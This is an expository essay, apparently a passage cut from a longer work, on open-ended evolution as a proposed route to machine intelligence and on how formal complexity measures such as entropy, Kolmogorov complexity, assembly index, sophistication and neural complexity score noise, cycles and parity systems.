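# Open-ended evolution and complexity as an objective: defining complexity, and whether pursuing it yields intelligence

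## Open-ended evolution and the proposal to pursue complexity

Open-ended evolution is an evolutionary process that keeps producing new, and on many accounts more complex, things without settling down. Life on Earth is the example that nearly everyone accepts. Over roughly four billion years it has gone from single cells to animals with language, and most scientists think it has not finished. Researchers study such processes mainly in artificial life, a field that investigates living systems by simulating or building lifelike ones. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to work by Lindgren in 1991 and Thomas Ray in 1996.

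Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence, although nobody had set that as its goal. Some people in artificial life and AI also hope that a similar process in a computer might produce machine intelligence without anyone having to work out what intelligence consists of. The boldest version of this idea gives the process the single, very general goal of making things more and more complex.

### Evolution as a search

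In the survey chapter *Artificial Life*, Bedau quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith on the ingredients of evolution, which are multiplication, heredity and variation. Any population with these properties will become better adapted to its surroundings over time. None of them is specific to biology, so evolution can also happen in a computer.

A simple evolutionary search might look for the string of six binary digits with the most ones. Suppose it starts with four random strings, 001000, 010010, 000000 and 100110, which contain one, two, zero and three ones. It keeps the best two, 100110 and 010010, copies each twice, and flips one random digit in every copy. The first might yield 100111 and 000110, and the second 011010 and 010000. Two of the four copies have fewer ones than their parents, but the average has risen from 1.5 ones in the starting strings to 2.5. After some more rounds, 111111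 turns up. Any further flip would remove a one, so the search ends there.

Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, lists three parts that such an evolutionary algorithm needs: an encoding (here the string), a way of reproducing with changes (copy and flip), and an objective or fitness function, which scores each candidate to determine which ones the computer keeps and copies. The objective makes the procedure useful but also keeps it from being open-ended. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, an essay for AI researchers, complain that most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. These algorithms also discard anything that does not raise the score at once, even a precursor of something better.

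Natural selection has no scoring formula; some organisms survive and reproduce more than others. Ray's Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, has none either. Its "organisms" are short computer programs that copy themselves inside a shared block of memory and compete for processor time. Ray started it with a single self-copying ancestor. The system removes older programs to make room, copying errors supply variation, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. What helps a program also depends on its neighbours. For example, resistance to parasites, which exploit other programs' code, becomes useful only after parasites appear.

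The line between the two kinds of selection is not entirely sharp, because the designer of Tierra still chose the memory, the removal rule and the ancestor. Hannun arranges the options by how much the designer specifies, from "emergent evolution", where even self-copying has to arise by itself, to ordinary machine learning. Building in fewer assumptions means fewer wrong ones, but also far more computation that produces nothing of interest. The experimenter also has to notice when something interesting has happened, which may not be obvious in a huge simulation. This is one reason to want a measure of complexity even when it plays no part in selection.

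### Agents, networks and grids

Many simulations evolve agents rather than strings. An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and it is often controlled by an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Different weights give different behaviour, so mutation can work on the weights. Bedau contrasts this with the usual way of training networks, in which a teacher supplies the right answers and the learning then stops. An agent in a simulated world gets its input from that world, its actions affect its own survival, and often the only learning algorithm is natural selection.

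A cellular automaton is an even simpler system, a grid of cells that each update by a fixed rule based on the states of their neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. If three living cells are in a row, each end cell has one living neighbour and dies, the middle one has two and survives, and the cells directly above and below the middle have three and come alive. The row becomes a column, and on the next step it turns back. Other starting patterns crawl across the grid, and carefully arranged patterns can form a general-purpose computer, though none of this is obvious from the rule.

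The smallest cellular automata have one row of cells and two states, and a cell's next state depends on itself and the cell on either side. That allows 2³ = 8 local situations and so 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram sorted their behaviour into four classes: uniform, periodic, disordered, and one in which localised structures form and travel. A person can look at all 256 rules. A two-dimensional grid in which each cell has eight neighbours allows 2⁵¹² rules, a number with 155 digits, so any search for the interesting ones needs an automatic way to recognise them.

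Intelligence here means the ability to do well at many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This is close to Hannun's view that machines in 2021 most lacked the ability to generalise to more tasks and to do so faster. The definition is useful because it does not refer to complexity, and so leaves open whether intelligence and complexity go together.

### What counts as open-ended

Researchers have argued over the definition of open-ended evolution for decades, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus. Part of the difficulty is that "open-ended" can mean either that a process does not stop or that it has no set objective, as Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. A system caught in a repeating cycle meets only the first condition, while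 a roll of the dice meets only the second. They think the useful sense requires both, which is a problem for a search that has "more complexity" as its objective, because somebody chose its direction even if it never stops.

The larger dispute is about what open-ended evolution has to keep producing. Tim Taylor wrote in 1999 that it should keep producing new forms rather than stop at some optimal or stable position, but added that this does not imply progress of any sort. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues required in 2008 that complexity be able to increase indefinitely, and others require that it actually do so.

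Endless novelty alone seems too weak a criterion for open-ended evolution. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple model by Arend Hintze that keeps generating new entities, all different but statistically similar, much as a random number generator would. Endless growth of complexity seems too strict a criterion, since bacteria have produced novelty for billions of years while remaining bacteria. Banzhaf and colleagues conclude that unbounded novelty is necessary but not sufficient for open-endedness, and that unbounded complexity is sufficient but not necessary.

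The two camps may be closer than they look, because there are only so many simple things, and continued novelty eventually requires more complex ones. Six binary digits, for example, allow only 64 different strings. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* makes this argument but adds that if the number of possible forms grows exponentially with complexity, further growth in complexity may stop mattering beyond some level. A hundred binary digits allow about 10³⁰ strings, and a machine that printed a billion new ones every second would need about forty trillion years to finish. Novelty of this sort is endless for practical purposes, even at a fixed length. It may not be novelty anyone cares about, so some definitions name an observer for whom the products must be new or interesting.

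Those who prefer the complexity reading can at least state it exactly. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) takes a complexity measure C and calls a system open-ended with respect to C if, for every time t, there is a time t′ at which the system's complexity is greater:

C(state at t′) > C(state at t).

If C takes whole-number values, this means C has no upper bound. It allows large drops in C along the way, but a stronger version in the same work forbids significant ones. Whether a system meets either version depends on the choice of C.

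Workshops have tried to define open-ended evolution by listing its kinds. One in York separated the ongoing generation of adaptive novelty from the ongoing growth of complexity. A later one in Tokyo grouped new entities, new adaptations and more complex entities as "interesting" new things. It had separate categories for evolution that improves its own capacity to evolve, for major transitions such as single cells joining into bodies, and for changes of meaning, as in the evolving use of tags on web services. Packard and colleagues, who drew up the Tokyo list, admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective and that they reached no consensus. In 2015, Emily Dolson and colleagues had instead listed warning signs that evolution is not open-ended, including a population that stops changing, a lack of novelty and a lack of growing complexity. A system can therefore fail on one count and pass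 on another. This seems the most workable approach, though it doesn't define the steps between "clearly not" and "strongly" open-ended.

### The arrow of complexity

Bedau's "arrow of complexity" hypothesis, stated in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life* (1998), is that in open-ended evolutionary systems the functional organisation of the most complex products generally tends to become more complex over time. Bedau modelled it on the arrow of entropy in the second law of thermodynamics. The evidence in its favour is the sequence from bacteria to cells with nuclei, to many-celled bodies, to large vertebrates with elaborate senses, to creatures with language and technology.

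The hypothesis is about peak complexity, not average complexity, so the continued abundance of bacteria doesn't contradict it. It also applies only to open-ended systems, and the meaning of "open-ended" is disputed. If open-ended evolution means evolution in which complexity keeps growing, the hypothesis is true by definition, so it is an empirical claim only if the term means something else, such as continual novelty.

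Bedau set it against the view of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who imagined replaying the tape of life with different accidents. Gould was sure that evolution would take a radically different path, and inferred that no law lay behind the path it actually took. The philosopher Daniel Dennett expected the opposite, because flight and eyesight have evolved several times and natural selection tends to find whatever is useful enough. Bedau replied that both were guessing, because we have only one history of life and it is hard to tell a trend from an accident in a single case. Simulations could supply many histories, but in 1998 nobody had run the experiment, and it was not clear how to build a system open-ended enough for it.

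The dispute was partly about words. Miconi (2008) points out in *Evolution and Complexity* that Gould explicitly accepted that the most complex organism has become more complex over time, but denied that a built-in drive caused the rise. Miconi reads Bedau's hypothesis as making no claim about the cause. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to use evolution to produce complexity, because maximum complexity can rise through undirected change, which is slow.

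### From a hypothesis about life to a proposal about AI

Bedau was proposing a test of a scientific idea, but others have proposed open-endedness as a way to build AI. Stanley and colleagues wrote that it could be a path to AI, or even "the path", because open-ended evolution produced human intellects. They also argued that the process that produced the brain may be much simpler to describe than the brain itself, which has trillions of connections, and so might be easier to program.

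In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems*, Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov (2019) suggest that open-ended evolution might be a prerequisite for general AI, meaning AI with broad learning abilities, and that a metric for the growth of complexity could help people design systems that evolve this way. They derive their own metric from how well a computer can compress or predict a pattern, and use it to pick promising cellular automata out of large families. They chose automata because these don't presuppose creatures, food or a body plan. They decline to define intelligence or life, but explicitly assume that a system with the potential to develop intelligence should be able to preserve itself and grow in complexity.

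*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) gives the most developed version of the hope that an open-ended process could produce general intelligence, and it does not mention a complexity score. It contrasts a "manual" approach, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then somehow assemble them, with AI-generating algorithms, which would start simple and learn how to produce general AI. Clune proposes automating the design of network architectures, the design of learning algorithms, and the creation of environments to learn in, and considers the last of these the hardest and least studied.

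Two arguments support the plan. The first is that, in the history of machine learning, learned components have tended to replace hand-made ones. In computer vision, for instance, researchers spent years designing feature detectors by hand until, from about 2012, networks that learned their own did better. The second is that Darwinian evolution, a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", has already produced the human mind, starting from the simplest replicators.

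The main argument for the proposal is an existence proof: natural evolution produced intelligence. This gives the proposal only limited support. Clune concedes that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation, and that how to abstract what mattered from it is an open question. Hannun, who argues for more work of this kind, admits to reasoning from a sample of one. That sample is also biased, because anyone able to raise the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rarely that happens.

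To reduce the time evolution would need, Hannun proposes starting it from an organism that is already complex. For each possible starting point S in the history of life, Hannun adds the complexity C(S) of the most advanced organism, which the designer would have to build in, to the time T(S) that evolution then took to reach human intelligence, with both suitably scaled. The best starting point is the S with the smallest sum, which Hannun places near the first large many-celled organisms. This estimate is only as reliable as Hannun's own judgement of how complex each organism was.

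Some AI researchers still appeal to nature now that large language models exist. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese AI company, cites the self-directed, open-ended curiosity of living things as one of several signs that there are other routes to intelligence. According to Soros and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues (2024) go further and hold that open-endedness is essential for any superhuman AI.

### Three separate claims

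Arguments for pursuing complexity tend to run three claims together, and any of them could fail while the others held.

The proposal to pursue complexity assumes, among other things, that complexity can be measured. Measuring it requires a formula that takes a candidate, whether a string, a pattern or a creature, and returns a number. The number should be high for things that are complex in the sense people mean when they call an animal complex, and low for static on a screen. A search that uses complexity as its objective cannot begin without such a formula. Evolution on Earth did not need one, but a biologist needs one to tell whether complexity has risen.

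Another is that a search can increase complexity without limit. A good measure does not guarantee this. Counting ones accurately measures how many ones a string has, but the search in the example still stopped at six. Longer strings would only raise that maximum, and a real simulation may hit other limits first, such as its memory or the lack of any advantage in being more elaborate.

Another claim is that a search which increases complexity yields intelligence. Cisneros and colleagues say only that open-ended evolution might be a prerequisite for general AI, and a process can meet a prerequisite without ever producing a mind. Miconi's definition of functional complexity counts interacting parts and how much they differ, provided that together they bring about some result. By that standard a Rube Goldberg machine, which does a trivial job in a needlessly intricate way, is complex, but it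 would be no use at an unfamiliar task. Supporters of the proposal therefore need a reason to think that growing complexity leads to minds in particular, or at least produces them often enough for a search to find one. Clune's existence proof is a single case in which complexity and intelligence both appeared, which cannot show whether one brought about the other.

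## What the formal measures of complexity reward

Researchers have proposed many formulas for complexity, which are easier to compare using three strings of 1,000 binary digits. The first is all zeros. The second records 1,000 flips of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third is the first 1,000 binary digits of pi, which begin 11001001000011111101. The second and third strings look alike, but a short program can produce the digits of pi, whereas no program much shorter than the full record will reproduce the flips.

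A formula that matched ordinary judgement would score all three low, perhaps with pi a little above the other two.

### Entropy and program length

Shannon entropy comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. As *Measuring complexity* (2019) explains, Shannon held that a message carries information only if the receiver could not have predicted it with certainty. An outcome with probability p brings log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy of a source is its average surprise:

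H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is easy to calculate from known probabilities.

Strictly, entropy is a property of a source, not of a single string. A source that prints only zeros has an entropy of 0, and 1,000 fair coin flips have an entropy of 1,000 bits. The entropy assigned to the binary digits of pi depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows they are the digits of pi can predict every one and assigns an entropy of 0, while someone who only counts digits finds ones and zeros about equally often and estimates nearly 1 bit per digit.

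Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, so random noise scores highest. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, objects that most information-theoretic measures share this trait, although living things lie somewhere between minimal and maximal entropy. The same problem occurs in machine learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe a learning program that earns a reward whenever its predictions fail. It gets stuck watching television static, which is always unpredictable but contains nothing to learn.

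The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. It is defined for a single string, without probabilities. A string of 1,000 zeros has a very small K, because "print 0 a thousand times" is enough to produce it. A string of 1,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has a K of about 1,000 bits. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ binary strings of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

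Like a string of zeros, a long run of pi's digits has low Kolmogorov complexity (K) for its length, because a short program can generate it. In an ordinary programming language, a compact program for pi takes a few dozen characters, or several hundred bits. That saves only part of the 1,000 bits needed to write out 1,000 binary digits, but nearly all of the million needed for a million digits. These figures vary with the language, and Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, object that the K of any finite object depends entirely on this choice. The usual answer is that changing the language alters K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two, which matters less as strings get longer but still matters quite a lot at 1,000 digits.

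No program can compute K for every string. One could try every program shorter than a given string and see which of them print it, but some will run for ever, and no general method can tell which. The search can therefore find short programs without establishing that it has found the shortest. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any given formal system has a constant L such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has a K above L, even though nearly all strings have a nearly maximal K. Patternless strings again score highest, but beyond a certain length the system cannot prove that a given string is one of them.

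Researchers usually estimate a string's complexity by compressing it and measuring the resulting file. Lempel–Ziv–Welch compression (LZW), for example, reads the string from left to right, keeps a table of the chunks it has met, and replaces each repeated chunk with a reference to the table. On a run of zeros, each step covers a chunk one digit longer than the last, so 45 steps cover 1,035 digits, enough for the whole string of zeros. A sequence of coin flips doesn't shrink, and neither do the digits of pi, because their chunks repeat no more often than they would by chance. Pi therefore looks as complex as the coin flips when measured by compressed size, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is low, like that of the zeros.

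Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a version of K that lies between the two, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string within r steps. It is computable in principle, though very slowly, because any program can be stopped after r steps. Pi has a short program if the limit is generous, but if the limit is tight enough, the shortest program that finishes in time is "return this string", as it is for the coin flips.

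### The assembly index and the argument over compression

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joins needed to build it from its basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. For strings, the parts are single characters and a join puts two pieces end to end. The string zbzbzc takes four joins, which make zb, zbz, zbzbz (zb followed by zbz) and finally zbzbzc. The string zzzbbc takes five because no joined piece can be reused.

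The 1,000 zeros need only twelve joins, which build runs of 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. Łukaszyk and Bieniawski proved that the lowest index for a string of length N equals the length of the shortest addition chain for N, the shortest list of numbers from 1 to N in which each number after 1 is the sum of two earlier ones or double an earlier one. The flips need far more. Each join picks two pieces from a stock that starts with two and grows by one each time, so 90 joins can produce at most (2 × 3 × … × 91)² strings, or about 2⁹³¹. Nearly every string of 1,000 digits therefore needs more than 90 joins, and there is no reason to expect the digits of pi to need fewer.

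Strings with the least repetition score highest. *Assembly Theory* (2025) gives 0001110 as an example of the longest binary strings for which reusing parts saves no joins. It has seven digits and takes six joins to build. Any longer binary string repeats a pair of digits that could be reused.

The chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and others have built a theory on this index, assembly theory, which also counts copies. For a collection of N objects it defines

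A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N,

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object and nᵢ is the number of copies. The reasoning is that chance might produce an elaborate molecule once but not ten thousand times, so a large number of copies points to life or to some other process of selection. An object with a single copy adds nothing to A, which rules out ordinary noise. It does not rule out copied noise. For a given N, and a given limit on the index, A is highest when every object is a copy of the same patternless one, so ten thousand photocopies of one page of static would do very well.

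Critics argue that the assembly index is a form of data compression. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) argue that the index equals the size of the object's smallest context-free grammar, the shortest list of replacement rules that expands into the object. They place it in the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, which zip files use, and say that ordinary compressors separate organic from non-organic compounds at least as well as the index does. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) concludes that using the index amounts to applying Shannon entropy with "extra steps".

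In *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025) use counterexamples to argue that the assembly index, the fewest joins needed to build an object when parts can be reused, is not equivalent to entropy or compression. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc have the same entropy when it is calculated from letter counts, but the first needs four joins and the second needs five. For a run of a single letter, the number of LZW compression steps grows with the square root of the length, while the assembly index grows with its logarithm. They also argue that finding the index is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, whereas the usual compressors are fast.

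Their other objection is that a molecule isn't more likely to form just because a short program can generate its sequence. A short program can generate the first 100 digits of the number e, for example. But before life existed there was no computer to run it, so a polymer whose units spelled out those digits was about as unlikely to form as any random one of the same length.

*Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (Masierak, 2026) partly supports both sides. It proves that a string's index equals the number of joining rules in its smallest straight-line grammar, a grammar that generates exactly one string, which is essentially the equivalence the critics claimed. But finding the smallest such grammar is NP-complete, so the index cannot be equivalent to LZW or entropy, which can be computed quickly, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly too. Masierak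 also considers the earlier proof by Kempes and colleagues flawed, because it allows only a predefined set of joins. Siebert and colleagues, who include Walker, now accept the correspondence and use grammar algorithms to find quick bounds on the index. Kempes and colleagues had already allowed that the index might be equivalent to some optimal form of compression.

For strings, then, the index is a kind of optimal compression, but the claim that it *is* Shannon entropy is overstated. Assembly theory adds a claim about molecules that a laboratory can test. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments, and the number of distinct fragments correlates with the index, so a chemist can estimate the index without knowing the molecule's structure. In the tested samples, molecules with an index above 15 and more than about 10,000 copies came only from living or technological sources.

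Robert Hazen and colleagues objected that natural minerals contain repeating units with an assembly index above 15. Walker's group replied that the threshold was meant only for organic molecules. That seems fair, but it means that every new kind of material needs its own threshold, and so far experiments have established only one. The chemical evidence hardly matters for a search inside a computer, where the index is just a compression measure that gives patternless strings the highest scores.

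### Why people want a peak in the middle

A cup of coffee is the usual illustration of what is wrong with these measures. At a conference in 2011, the physicist Sean Carroll showed three pictures of one, with the milk separate, half mixed in, and fully mixed. Entropy rises from each picture to the next, but the half-mixed cup, with its tendrils of milk, looks the most complex. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* takes up Carroll's question of why this happens and whether any formal measure would show it. The universe follows the same pattern, from a hot, uniform state, through one with galaxies and brains, to a cold, uniform state.

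Entropy and program length fall short as measures of complexity, as milk mixing in a cup shows. To describe the unmixed cup, it is enough to say where the milk ends. Describing the exact position of every drop in the fully mixed cup takes an enormous number of bits, so both measures rate it as highly complex, even though "evenly mixed" is enough for ordinary purposes. The half-mixed cup needs a long description even for ordinary purposes, because each tendril of milk has its own shape.

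Abdallah and Plumbley (2010), in *A measure of statistical complexity based on predictive information*, report general agreement that complexity should be low both for systems that are easy to predict and for completely random ones. A formula with that property is easy to write. *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content* (2026) measures complexity by how much surprise varies around its average. This variation is zero when one outcome is certain, because nothing is surprising, and when all outcomes are equally likely, because all are equally surprising. In the paper's test cases, the measure always peaks between order and equal probability, closer to order.

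A measure that peaks between order and randomness does not necessarily pick out anything interesting. For a single coin flip, the variance of the surprise is p(1 − p)(log₂((1 − p)/p))², where p is the chance of heads. It is largest when p is about 0.083, or one in twelve, so by this measure a heavily biased coin is the most complex, even though its flips are independent of one another.

### Regularities without the noise

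Sophistication is a more careful attempt, and the idea goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov. It splits the description of a string into the part that states its regularities and the part that records its accidents, and counts only the regularities. Formally, one looks for a set S of strings that contains x and in which x is a typical member:

Soph(x) = the smallest K(S) such that x is in S and K(x|S) ≥ log₂|S| − c.

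Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S, |S| is the number of members, K(x|S) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given S, and c is a small constant. Identifying a member of S by its position in the list takes log₂|S| bits. The condition requires that no program given S can output x using appreciably fewer bits, so x has no pattern beyond belonging to S.

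For the zeros and for pi, S can be the set that contains only that string, which a short program can list. For the flips, S can be the set of all strings of 1,000 digits, which a short program can also list. All three strings have low sophistication, as they should. So does a mixed string in which every second digit is 0 and the rest are coin flips. Its K is about 500 bits, but S can be the set of all strings with zeros in those places, which takes one line to describe.

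According to *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), some strings of n digits have a sophistication within a term of order log n of the maximum. But no one can prove that a particular string has a very high sophistication. The set containing only x always meets the condition, so the sophistication of x can exceed K(x) by at most a constant. A proof that x had a very high sophistication would therefore also prove that K(x) was very high, which Chaitin's theorem rules out. Like K, sophistication is uncomputable.

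Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced, rests on much the same idea. It measures the information in an object's regularities, but uses probability distributions where sophistication uses sets. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely and proves that incompressible strings are simple by this measure, while some strings score close to their own length. It also shows that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have an astronomically large logical depth.

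In its simplest form, Charles Bennett's logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to run. Bennett's own definition also admits programs that are nearly the shortest, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a single program. The zeros are shallow, and so are the flips, because their shortest program just prints them. Pi takes more arithmetic, so it is the deepest of the three. But a computer does that arithmetic in a fraction of a second, and *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) counts efficiently computable strings as not deep.

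One example of a deep string is a list recording whether each of the 1,000 shortest programs ever stops. The list can be described very briefly by giving the number of programs that stop, which takes ten bits, and a routine that runs them all in parallel until that many have finished. The routine takes as long as the slowest program that stops, and this time grows faster than any computable function as the list gets longer. Such a string is interesting, since many unsolved problems in mathematics come down to whether some program stops. But no search could compute its depth, or recognise the string on finding it. The most sophisticated strings are of the same kind, because they also encode which smaller programs stop.

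Neither measure, as it stands, gives the coffee cup the peak that Carroll wanted. If fixed rules govern the mixing, a complete description of the cup after t steps consists of the starting state, the rules and the number t. Only t changes, and writing it down takes about log₂ t bits, or about 20 bits after a million steps. If the mixing is random, the set of all states that the cup could have reached by step t has an equally short description, and the actual state is almost always a typical member of that set. In both cases the sophistication stays tiny.

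Aaronson's remedy is to limit computing time, both for the program that samples from S and for the one that picks out x. Under those limits, a program cannot rerun the cup's whole history and must describe the tendrils instead. He conjectures, without proof, that the resulting quantity is small, then large, then small again. Because the quantity is almost certainly intractable, he suggests testing the conjecture on a grid of black and white pixels that swap places at random, using compressed file size as a stand-in. He does not expect logical depth to peak, because once the outlines of the tendrils are specified, a program can fill in the drops quickly.

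Carroll, replying to Aaronson, preferred to measure the length of a program that describes what the eye can see, ignoring the individual drops. This requires deciding in advance how much detail the eye can see. Carroll considered that choice legitimate and even essential, but granted that it makes some people nervous. He also remarked that a cup left alone might mix evenly and never become very complex; he had stirred the one in his picture with a spoon.

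### Statistical complexity

James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed a measure called statistical complexity, which can be computed for many processes. It measures how much information about a process's past is needed to predict its future as well as possible. Two pasts count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions, and the statistical complexity is the entropy of these states.

A fair coin has one state, because past flips don't help predict the next one, so its statistical complexity is 0. A source that prints only zeros also has one state and scores 0. A source that always prints 0 after a 1, and flips a fair coin after a 0, has two states, because predicting the next digit requires remembering the last one. In the long run the last digit is 0 two thirds of the time, so the states have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the statistical complexity is 0.92 bits. The statistics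 of short blocks of pi's digits look like those of coin flips, so an estimate from the 1,000 digits comes out near 0.

The measure excludes noise and is quick to calculate for a process with a known, finite set of states. But a process that repeats a cycle of p steps has p equally likely states, one for each position in the cycle, and scores log₂ p bits. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) gives the same value for the excess entropy, a closely related measure of the information a process's past carries about its future. A cycle of 1,000 steps scores about 10 bits and one of a million steps about 20, and the score has no upper limit. A clock with enough positions on its dial would therefore score higher than the two-state source above, though its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

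### Neural complexity in three units

In 1994 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure for brains and other networks. They wanted it to be high when parts of a network are both specialised and coordinated. If every unit goes its own way there is no coordination, and if all of them do the same thing there is no specialisation. Their neural complexity compares subsets of different sizes. For a system X of n units,

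C_N(X) = Σₖ [⟨H(Xᵏ)⟩ − (k/n) H(X)], with k running from 1 to n,

where ⟨H(Xᵏ)⟩ is the average entropy of all subsets of k units. The bracket shows how far the typical subset of that size exceeds its proportional share of the entropy of the whole.

The number of subsets doubles with every added unit, and at 30 units there are already more than a billion. In 1998 Tononi and colleagues therefore introduced a simplified formula,

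C(X) = H(X) − Σᵢ H(xᵢ | the rest),

where H(xᵢ | the rest) is the uncertainty that remains about unit i when the states of all the others are known. This needs only n + 1 entropies, and it is the version that Yaeger computed for the agents of Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem.

Suppose three binary units are independent coin flips. The whole has 3 bits of entropy, and each unit keeps its full bit of uncertainty when the others are known, so the simplified formula gives 3 − 3 = 0. If all three units instead copy a single flip, the whole has 1 bit and the others determine each unit completely, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If two units are independent flips and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, the whole has 2 bits and any two units determine the third, so the result is 2 − 0 = 2.

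The original formula gives the copies and the exclusive-or the same score. Every subset of the copies has 1 bit of entropy, so single units contribute 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and pairs contribute 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. For the exclusive-or, single units contribute 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and pairs contribute 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The whole system always contributes 0, so both scores add up to 1.

| Three binary units | Entropy of the whole | Simplified formula | Original formula |
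|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one flip | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Two flips and their exclusive-or | 2 bits | 2 | 1 |

The exclusive-or is the smallest interesting case of a parity system, in which n − 1 units are independent fair coin flips and the last is set so that the number of ones is even. Computers use a bit like this last one, called a parity bit, to detect errors in stored data. For any n, a parity system has n − 1 bits of entropy and any n − 1 units determine the remaining one, so it scores n − 1.

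No system of n binary units can do better. The uncertainty left in one unit equals the entropy of the whole minus the entropy of the other n − 1 units, which is at most n − 1 bits. So each term in the sum is at least H(X) − (n − 1), and

C(X) ≤ H(X) − n[H(X) − (n − 1)] = (n − 1)(n − H(X)).

The score cannot exceed n − 1. If H(X) is n − 1 or less, this is because the formula only subtracts from H(X). If H(X) is greater than n − 1, the last bracket is less than 1 and the score falls below n − 1.

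Abdallah and Plumbley arrived at the same formula by another route and called it binding information. They proved the same maximum, and a version for units with more than two states. They found it intriguing that parity systems count as the most complex, since other researchers had shown that standard methods for learning a network's structure fail on them. If even one unit is hidden, the others look like independent coin flips.

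With 100 units, then, 99 coin flips and a parity bit score 99, while 100 copies of one flip score 1. A search could also reach the parity system one unit at a time without the score ever falling. If k of the units form a parity group and the rest are independent, the score is k − 1, so each unit that joins the group adds exactly one bit.

The original formula avoids this particular winner, but the systems it scores highly are no better, and none resembles a brain. With three units, its highest possible value is 1, and both the copies and the exclusive-or reach it. They also tie in larger networks, where each scores (n − 1)/2. With four units, each scores 1.5, while two coin flips that each appear twice score 1.67.

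People usually test a complexity measure on familiar cases such as a crystal, a gas and a brain, and neural complexity does well on those. A search can also reach unfamiliar candidates, and nothing in the formula ensures that its inventors would call the highest-scoring one complex. A measure that gives noise a low score can still give the highest score to a clock or a set of parity bits. Functional information and physical complexity depend on something outside the object, because they score it by what it does or by what it encodes about its surroundings. The measures in the table below depend only on the object or process itself, once someone has chosen the units and the programming language.

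| Measure | Can it be computed? | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Yes, from known probabilities | Noise, with all outcomes equally likely |
| Kolmogorov complexity | No, though any working program gives an upper limit | Patternless strings, which are nearly all strings |
| Compressed file size | Yes, quickly | Anything without repeats that the compressor can use, including noise and the digits of pi |
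| Assembly index | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete | Strings with the least reusable repetition |
| Sophistication | No | Strings that exist but that nobody can identify |
| Effective complexity | No | Strings of much the same kind, with astronomically large logical depth |
| Logical depth | No | Outputs of short programs that run for an extremely long time before stopping |
| Statistical complexity | Yes for a known process with finitely many states, otherwise only an estimate | Long cycles, with no upper limit as the cycle grows |
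| Neural complexity, simplified | Yes, from n + 1 entropies | Parity systems, at n − 1 bits for n binary units |
| Neural complexity, original | Yes, but the number of subsets doubles with each unit | For three binary units, copies and parity tie at 1 bit |

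## Whether complexity can be defined without circularity

To keep noise, clocks and parity bits from scoring as highly complex, researchers usually define complexity using something outside the object, such as the course of evolution, a ranking of organisms that people already accept, the object's function, or an observer who can learn from it. Any of these can make the definition circular, so that it assumes what it was supposed to help find out.

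A circular definition of complexity can make a claim such as "evolution increases complexity" true by definition. It can also prevent a search from starting, if the search needs what it is supposed to produce. Some definitions that look circular cause neither problem.

### Whatever evolution increases

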